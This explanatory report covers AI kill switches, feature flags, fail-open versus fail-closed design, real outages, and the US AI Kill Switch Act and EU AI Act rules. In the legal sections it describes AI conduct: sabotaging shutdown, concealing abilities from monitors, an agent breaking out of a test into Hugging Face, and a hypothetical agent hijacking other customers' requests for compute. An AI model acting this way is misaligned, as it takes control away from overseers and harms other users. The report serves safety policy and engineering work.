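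Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses, which averaged about $10 million a minute. But Knight had no procedures for an incident of this kind, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Staff had also missed 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system sent before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

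Reusing a flag is especially risky when the software is on users' devices. If an AI provider reuses an old flag's name for a new feature, turning the flag on might make an app last updated two years ago run the old feature. The provider can avoid this by never reusing a flag name.

### How old flags accumulate

Knight kept dead code for nine years, and other companies also leave flags in place long after they need them. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) used the change histories of two large open-source projects, Kubernetes and GitLab, to measure how long flags last. Kubernetes manages software across many machines, and GitLab is a developer platform whose rules limit most flags to six months or less.

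| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags in the code in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median time before removal | 734 days | 185 days |
| Flags older than any that developers had removed | 8 | 25 |

The medians account for flags that developers hadn't yet removed. An average of only the removed flags would be too low, because it would leave out many of the oldest. GitLab's median of 185 days is almost exactly its six-month maximum, so about half of its flags lasted longer than that. Some of them were ops flags, which have no limit, and the rules may have changed over the years.

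GitLab removes 88% of its flags and Kubernetes removes 74%, but GitLab adds so many that its total has grown faster, by about 79 flags a year compared with 13. A company can therefore delete most of its flags and still accumulate hundreds of them. Some developers follow a "one in, one out" rule, which requires them to remove an old flag before adding a new one.

These figures are imprecise because reorganizing the Kubernetes file that lists the flags made some flags look as if developers had removed them and added them again. On one day in April 2022, this and a clean-up produced 112 apparent additions and 123 removals. Both projects are open source, and companies that sell AI products may behave differently.

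A clean-up program that deletes flags nobody has changed for a year could remove the kill switches a provider most needs in an emergency, because a flag's age doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Providers can prevent this by labelling kill switches as permanent and testing them regularly, and by giving every other flag an owner and an expiry date.

### When a setting can't be read

A program also needs a rule for what to do when it can't read a setting or reach a safety check. It can carry on without the check (fail open), refuse the request (fail closed), or use the last good value (fail stale).

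A Cloudflare outage in November 2025 shows how much this choice matters. The company uses a machine-learning classifier to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, it sends its servers a new file listing the traits the classifier should consider. A database change filled this file with duplicates (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, but the faulty file contained more than 200.

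On servers with Cloudflare's newer software, the program that handled web traffic crashed, so the sites behind it stopped working. The older software kept running but scored every request zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, once engineers restored an earlier version of the file.

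Failing stale would have prevented most of this, since the previous file still worked and was only minutes old. Cloudflare has now adopted this approach and says that if the same fault occurred again, its servers would reject the new file and keep the old one. If they had no old file, they would let traffic through without a bot score.

A default score can make a program fail open or closed without anyone having chosen which. For Cloudflare customers who blocked bots, a default score of zero blocked everyone. With the same default, an AI product that refuses requests scoring above 0.8 for danger would let everything through.

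In February 2026, a fault in an AI safety check had the same effect as failing closed. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. For nearly two hours, many business customers got error messages instead of answers. The fault also affected products that Google had built on Gemini, including its AI support agent. Google restored the service by reversing the change and adding capacity.

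We can compare the consequences of each choice using the earlier example of a product that gets ten million requests a day, 1,000 of which seek dangerous help. If its classifier fails for two hours, the product gets about 833,000 requests during the failure, and about 83 of them are harmful.

| What the provider does for two hours | Harmful requests that reach the model | Harmless requests refused |
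|---|---|---|
| The classifier works normally, at the medium threshold | 4 | 8,300 |
| Fail open | 83 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 833,000 |
| Use a simpler backup classifier (catches 80%, blocks 0.1% of harmless requests) | 17 | 830 |

Compared with failing open, failing closed refuses about 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. This could be worthwhile if the harmful requests might help somebody build a weapon, but it is hardly worthwhile if the classifier only filters out swearing. The backup stops most of the harm with little disruption, but the provider must keep it ready and run it separately from the main classifier so that one fault doesn't disable both.

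The table assumes that people behave the same way during the outage as they do normally. But if a product fails open and attackers find out, they will send more harmful requests while they can, and some may try to cause the next outage by overloading the classifier. If the product fails closed, anyone who can crash the classifier can take the product offline.

Different parts of an AI product can fail in different ways.

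| What fails | A reasonable choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The flag service, when the server has a recent saved value | Fail stale | A switch flipped during the failure won't reach that server |
| The flag service, when the saved value is old or missing | Turn dangerous features off and leave harmless ones on | Users may lose a feature that worked |
| A new classifier file | Keep the previous classifier | It may miss the newest attacks |
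| The whole classifier service, when the harm could be severe | Use a backup, or fail closed for the features that need the check | Users lose those features until the service recovers |
| The whole classifier service, when the harm is mild | Fail open and check the logged answers later | Some bad answers reach users |

A classifier can fail stale only by reverting to an earlier version. The software can't reuse the classifier's last score, because that score was for a different request.

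The second row matters most for a feature that the provider has suspended. If a server restarts without a saved value while the flag service is down, and the code defaults to "on", the suspended feature will run again on that server. The default should therefore be "off" for any feature that could do serious harm.

### Reaching the controls during an outage

A working switch is no use if nobody can reach it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and during both the November and December outages, those products kept staff from using tools they needed for the repair. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings either, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel depended on a service that had also failed, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In June, Google's page for announcing outages went down along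 with the services it reported on, which is why the first public report took an hour.

An AI provider could create the same kind of circular dependency if its staff controlled their flags through an AI agent. Disabling a faulty model might then disable the agent they needed to restore service.

Cloudflare responded by building backup ways to log in to 18 important services. It also gave emergency access to more people, where previously only a handful had it. This makes a quick repair more likely but creates more accounts that an attacker could steal. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees practised the new procedures together.

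Drills are most useful when they include unusual conditions. On October 20, 2026, a Google data centre in the UK lost power after a cable failed and its backup generators didn't start. Google Cloud explains that engineers had disconnected one of the building's two supplies for repairs. Sensors still detected voltage on the disconnected cable, so the control system treated the building as powered. When staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, the same reading blocked them. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted about six hours. A quarterly generator test six days earlier had found other problems but hadn't prevented this one. A kill-switch drill could similarly be run with the usual login system down or some servers unreachable.

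### Should a kill switch skip the staged rollout?

Three reasonable principles conflict when a provider designs an emergency switch:

1. A switch that stops a harmful feature should act on every server at once.
2. Any change that acts on every server at once can break every server at once.
3. A company should stage any change that could break every server at once.

The second and third principles together imply that a kill switch needs a staged rollout, which contradicts the first.

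The first principle is weaker than it looks, because a staged switch still stops some of the harm at every step. Suppose the switch for the earlier image generator, which made 20 harmful pictures a minute, turns the feature off for 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with a two-minute pause at each step, before turning it off for everyone. The generator would make about 126 harmful pictures during those eight minutes. The relative increase is largest for providers with fast detection. Staging adds 1.5% to the total of 8,505 in the case where complaints and decisions took seven hours, but nearly doubles the total, from 145 to 271, in the case where a monitor flipped the switch after two minutes.

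The second principle is true, but the probability of a breakdown varies a great deal. Suppose an instant switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the whole product down for 25 minutes. At ten million requests a day, about 174,000 requests would fail during the outage, so the expected number of failures is 174. Most people would probably accept that to prevent 126 harmful pictures. If nobody has ever tested the switch and the chance is 1 in 10, the expected number rises to 17,400, and staging looks more attractive.

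Cloudflare has largely accepted the third principle. After the November outage, it promised to stage its configuration changes and to add more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, before it had finished the staging work, one of its existing kill switches caused the December outage. The company then gave the staging work priority over all its other work, under a programme called Code Orange. It wrote that the ability to change its network almost instantly was useful but "rarely necessary".

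By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. Snapstone monitors the servers as the change spreads and reverses it if something goes wrong. It can handle a data file like the one that failed in November or a flag like the one in December. For one of its services, Cloudflare also runs separate copies for different groups of customers and releases changes first to those who don't pay. A faulty change should therefore break only a small share of traffic before the system reverses it.

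This would probably have contained both outages, since each caused obvious errors within minutes. But Cloudflare says only that it stages internal changes "in most cases", and some exceptions are justified. A customer under attack needs a new security rule to work in seconds, and in December, staging the correction would have kept some websites down for longer.

The exceptions can be much safer than the switch that failed in December. A fast path for AI features could have these properties:

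- It carries only the name of a feature and the word "off". It can't deliver a file that is too large or a policy with blank fields.
- The server checks it at the start of the function that does the harmful work and returns a fixed refusal. No later code depends on a result that the function didn't produce.
- It works without the product's usual login system, flag service or model.
- Staff use it regularly on a small share of live traffic.

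Rehearsals disrupt users very little. If a provider turns off image generation for a random 1% of users for one minute a week, the average user loses 0.6 seconds of access a week. The rehearsals should cover every kind of request, because Cloudflare's staff had used their switch before, but never on the kind of rule that broke. Rehearsals on a small share of users can still miss faults that appear only when the feature is off for everyone. For example, if people whose image requests fail all start using another feature, they might overload it.

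A provider can also add a very short canary. Cloudflare's alerts detected the December fault in about three minutes. Testing a kill switch on 1% of servers for three minutes would allow about 60 more harmful pictures in the image example, but could prevent a complete outage. This seems a sensible default for most harmful features, and the operator should be able to skip the canary when a few minutes' delay could lead to deaths or when the provider has rehearsed the switch that week.

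Turning a feature back on is rarely urgent, so it should always go through the normal staged rollout. If the fast path could also turn features on, a mistake or a stolen password could restore a dangerous feature everywhere within seconds.

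## What shutdown and withdrawal laws would require of this machinery

Providers have mostly decided for themselves which switches to build and how often to test them. A bill in the US Congress would make some switches compulsory for the largest AI companies, and the European Union's AI Act lets regulators order some systems off the market. Providers can already do most of what these texts require for models on their own servers, but neither gives a figure for how quickly a switch must reach every user.

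### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, 90 days after enactment to issue a rule. Covered companies would then have to maintain the technical capability to:

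- stop inference, the computation that produces a model's outputs
- terminate users' access
- suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to the severity and urgency of the risk. These include throttling the system, disabling or restricting one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Because the Secretary only has to consider requiring these measures, the final rule could leave out switches for individual capabilities, and a company that could only turn off whole models and individual accounts might still comply.

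| Measure | Status in the bill | What a provider could use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Required | A block in front of the model, plus checks on queued jobs | Agents that check only at the start keep running |
| Terminate user access | Required | The access checks | The company's own staff and programs may keep using the model |
| Suspend an account, user or use pattern | Required | Account records and classifiers | Users who share a key look alike, and honest users can match a pattern |
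| Shut down | Required | Taking the model's servers out of service | Restarting a large model takes time |
| Throttle | To consider | Rate limits, a lower rollout percentage or fewer servers | Some harmful requests still get through |
| Disable or restrict a capability | To consider | A flag for a tool, or a classifier for a topic | Topic filters make mistakes |
| Move to an earlier version | To consider | The flag that names the model version | The provider needs spare servers, and the old version may share the fault |

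After a serious incident, the Secretary could order "proportionate" action. For a fault in web browsing, that might mean turning off browsing alone, but a company without a flag for browsing would have to turn off the whole model or build the flag while the harm continued.

The bill applies to an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model released in June would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill wouldn't cover it until January at the earliest. New models would therefore be excluded in the months when their faults are least known. The Secretary could close this gap through the yearly update of these definitions that the bill requires from CISA.

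Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

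The last category has no minimum level of harm. Read broadly, it could include a chatbot that flatters users to win their approval, although the bill's examples are more serious, such as a model gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), this might exclude the event that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Lieu's office says the bill addresses that incident. The exclusion covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that it stopped applying when the agent escaped. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which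 the bill doesn't define.

A company that broke the rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either penalty could exceed its revenue. One that earned $20 billion a year would earn about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to shut down. The government could then ask a court to intervene.

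At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended in early January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The origin of "deployment corrections"

The bill calls its graduated measures a "deployment-corrections framework". The phrase probably comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report argues that developers should be able to restrict a model after release, because tests can miss dangers and users can find ways to make a model more capable.

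| Type of correction | Example | Closest match in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block a group that misuses the model | Required |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | To consider |
| Restrictions on capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or stop users from retraining the model | To consider |
| Restrictions on use | Forbid high-stakes applications, or limit access to tools | Partly required, through use patterns |
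| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Required |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest frequency limits for misinformation, where the number of outputs matters, and output filters for dangerous biological designs. Halving the speed of an image generator roughly halves the number of harmful pictures, but slowing a model only delays someone who needs a single answer about a weapon.

The framework has four stages, based on a US government guide to handling computer security incidents:

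1. **Preparation.** The developer identifies possible dangers, sets thresholds for acting and decides who can act. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who can't safely lose the service.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data from tests, logs, users and news reports, and investigate alerts.
3. **Execution.** They contain the harm, try to fix its cause, tell the authorities and move critical customers to the fallbacks.
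4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outside experts, before restoring the service. It also examines why it missed the danger.

One of their hypothetical cases shows why the decision about who can shut down a model matters. An AI agent starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power for its task. When over 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has confirmed an attack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

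*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts the same range of corrections and adds that they depend on thresholds and on continuous logging and monitoring. The bill borrows the graduated measures, the fallbacks and part of the follow-up, but doesn't require companies to set thresholds, train staff or name someone who can act at night. In an emergency, those steps shorten the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do, which is often far longer than the time it takes to use the switch.

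### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall separately. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies once deployers have the system, and is any measure meant to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is a person or organization that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

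These terms come from laws on physical products. A manufacturer withdraws a faulty toaster by stopping sales, and recalls it by asking buyers to send it back. The user of a hosted AI service has nothing to send back, so the relevant part of the definition is "disabling the use". The table gives a plausible reading for different kinds of AI product.

| | Hosted service | On-device model | Published weights |
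|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Change a prompt, filter, flag or model version | Send a new setting or an update | Publish a new version, which leaves old copies unchanged |
| Withdraw | Refuse new customers | Stop offering the model or app | Remove the download |
| Recall | Refuse existing customers too | Disable or delete every installed copy | Ask people to delete their copies |

A provider can recall a hosted service in minutes using the same access checks it uses every day. An order would cover only the EU market, so the provider could shut the service off only in EU countries, though it would get some users' locations wrong.

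The definition of recall fits consumers less well. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer, so cutting off their access may not literally be a recall. It could still count as a withdrawal if the provider supplies the service anew with each use. A regulator could avoid the question by ordering both a recall and a withdrawal.

Both definitions also cover any measure "aiming" at a result, so a developer that asks everyone to delete a set of published weights has arguably attempted a recall, even if thousands of copies survive.

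### The provider's duty and the regulators' powers

Article 20 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A narrow correction is enough if it fixes the violation, so a provider with good feature flags can keep more of its product running. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. That control may stop only one customer's copy, unlike a provider's kill switch, which can stop every copy.

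The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and changed who enforces parts of the Act.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
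| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hosted product that changes often could lose the exemption quickly.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office also supervises most products built on a model from the same company, which would include many well-known chatbots. It can order these products to be withdrawn or recalled.

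These procedures are slow compared with a kill switch. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a product, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before finding that a company has broken the rules, the office must share its preliminary findings. It then gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

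The ban on sexual images comes closest to requiring controls on a single feature. It covers systems built to make such images, and systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse". Suggested measures include filters, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. A provider that could disable photo editing alone would have an obvious way to respond to a case like Grok's. The regulation's preamble says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and names open-source releases as an example. A developer that no longer controls the copies would therefore be expected to do less to correct misuse.

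### What the texts leave open

**Time to effect.** The US bill requires a company to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out an emergency order, but sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. In the EU, Article 20 requires providers to act "immediately", while Article 79 lets national authorities give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. At 20 harmful pictures a minute, the image generator described earlier would make about 600,000 in those three weeks.

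A more useful rule would set a measurable target, such as refusing 99.9% of requests for a named feature within 15 minutes of an order. The deadline would also have to cover tasks already in progress. Installed apps would need a separate target, because even Meta's emergency pushes take more than a day to reach some phones.

The US bill requires the government to check a shutdown only after the company has confirmed it. CISA could use its investigative powers earlier, but the bill doesn't require a test of the switch or a drill like Cloudflare's. CISA would publish shutdown standards, but they would be voluntary and could come out 90 days after the binding rule was due. In the EU, a provider must assess a high-risk system, including its stop button, before selling it, but that assessment doesn't show whether a central switch will reach every server two years later.

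The US bill also forgives any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could protect a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days of the failure. If a company never tested its switch and so never discovered a defect, the 30 days would not begin. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exemption or by requiring regular tests.

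The US bill covers companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". This probably excludes models that people download and run themselves, though when CISA updates the definitions, it must consider how companies release their weights. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the EU Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

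The US bill could directly cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from someone else's model. It would not cover a host that earned $400 million, so the developer would need a contract obliging the host to act. The bill has no exception for isolated military networks, where a developer may have no switch to use.

After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, meaning the data its systems record about their operation. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt or classifier, so investigators trying to reproduce a fault would also need the prompts, the flag values and a record of when each one changed. The bill does not name these additional records, and some logs may be gone by the time an order arrives.

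An order has no expiry date, and there is no test a company must pass to end it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, which might take months to rule.

### Whether a mandate would add anything

The bill's supporters argue that a company's current ability to stop its models is not enough. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees this ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switches to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expects companies with better controls to win more customers. Lieu's office adds that the government had to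 "awkwardly" use an export law in June to stop two Anthropic models.

That episode also supports the opposite view, since Anthropic shut down both models on the evening it received the order, without a kill-switch law. Large providers already use access checks and account suspensions every day, so requiring the four capabilities would change little for a hosted model. The bill's larger effect would be to let the government decide when a company must use those capabilities.

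Companies may also hesitate to use the switches they have. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. They worry that a company will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on, especially if rivals keep theirs running. This concern is a better argument for a mandate than the claim that the technology is missing, but it supports requiring clear thresholds and protection for customers more than requiring another off switch.

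The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens by dismissing the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does say who would use it: the Secretary, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But Frazier's other two concerns apply well to the bill, because it defines loss of control broadly and makes narrower measures optional.

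The emergency power may also be narrower than some supporters think. The bill lets the Secretary issue an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, whereas Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The June dispute concerned a way around a model's safeguards, which may not have qualified as a covered incident. Congress could let the Secretary act on credible risks, but this would make the power easier to abuse. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge already found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

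TechTarget reports that companies have already begun asking AI vendors for similar capabilities in their contracts. A contract can specify what neither law does, such as a maximum time to disable one tool and a test every three months. It should also let the provider suspend a dangerous feature without breaching its availability commitments, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the provider might have to compensate customers when it uses the switch.
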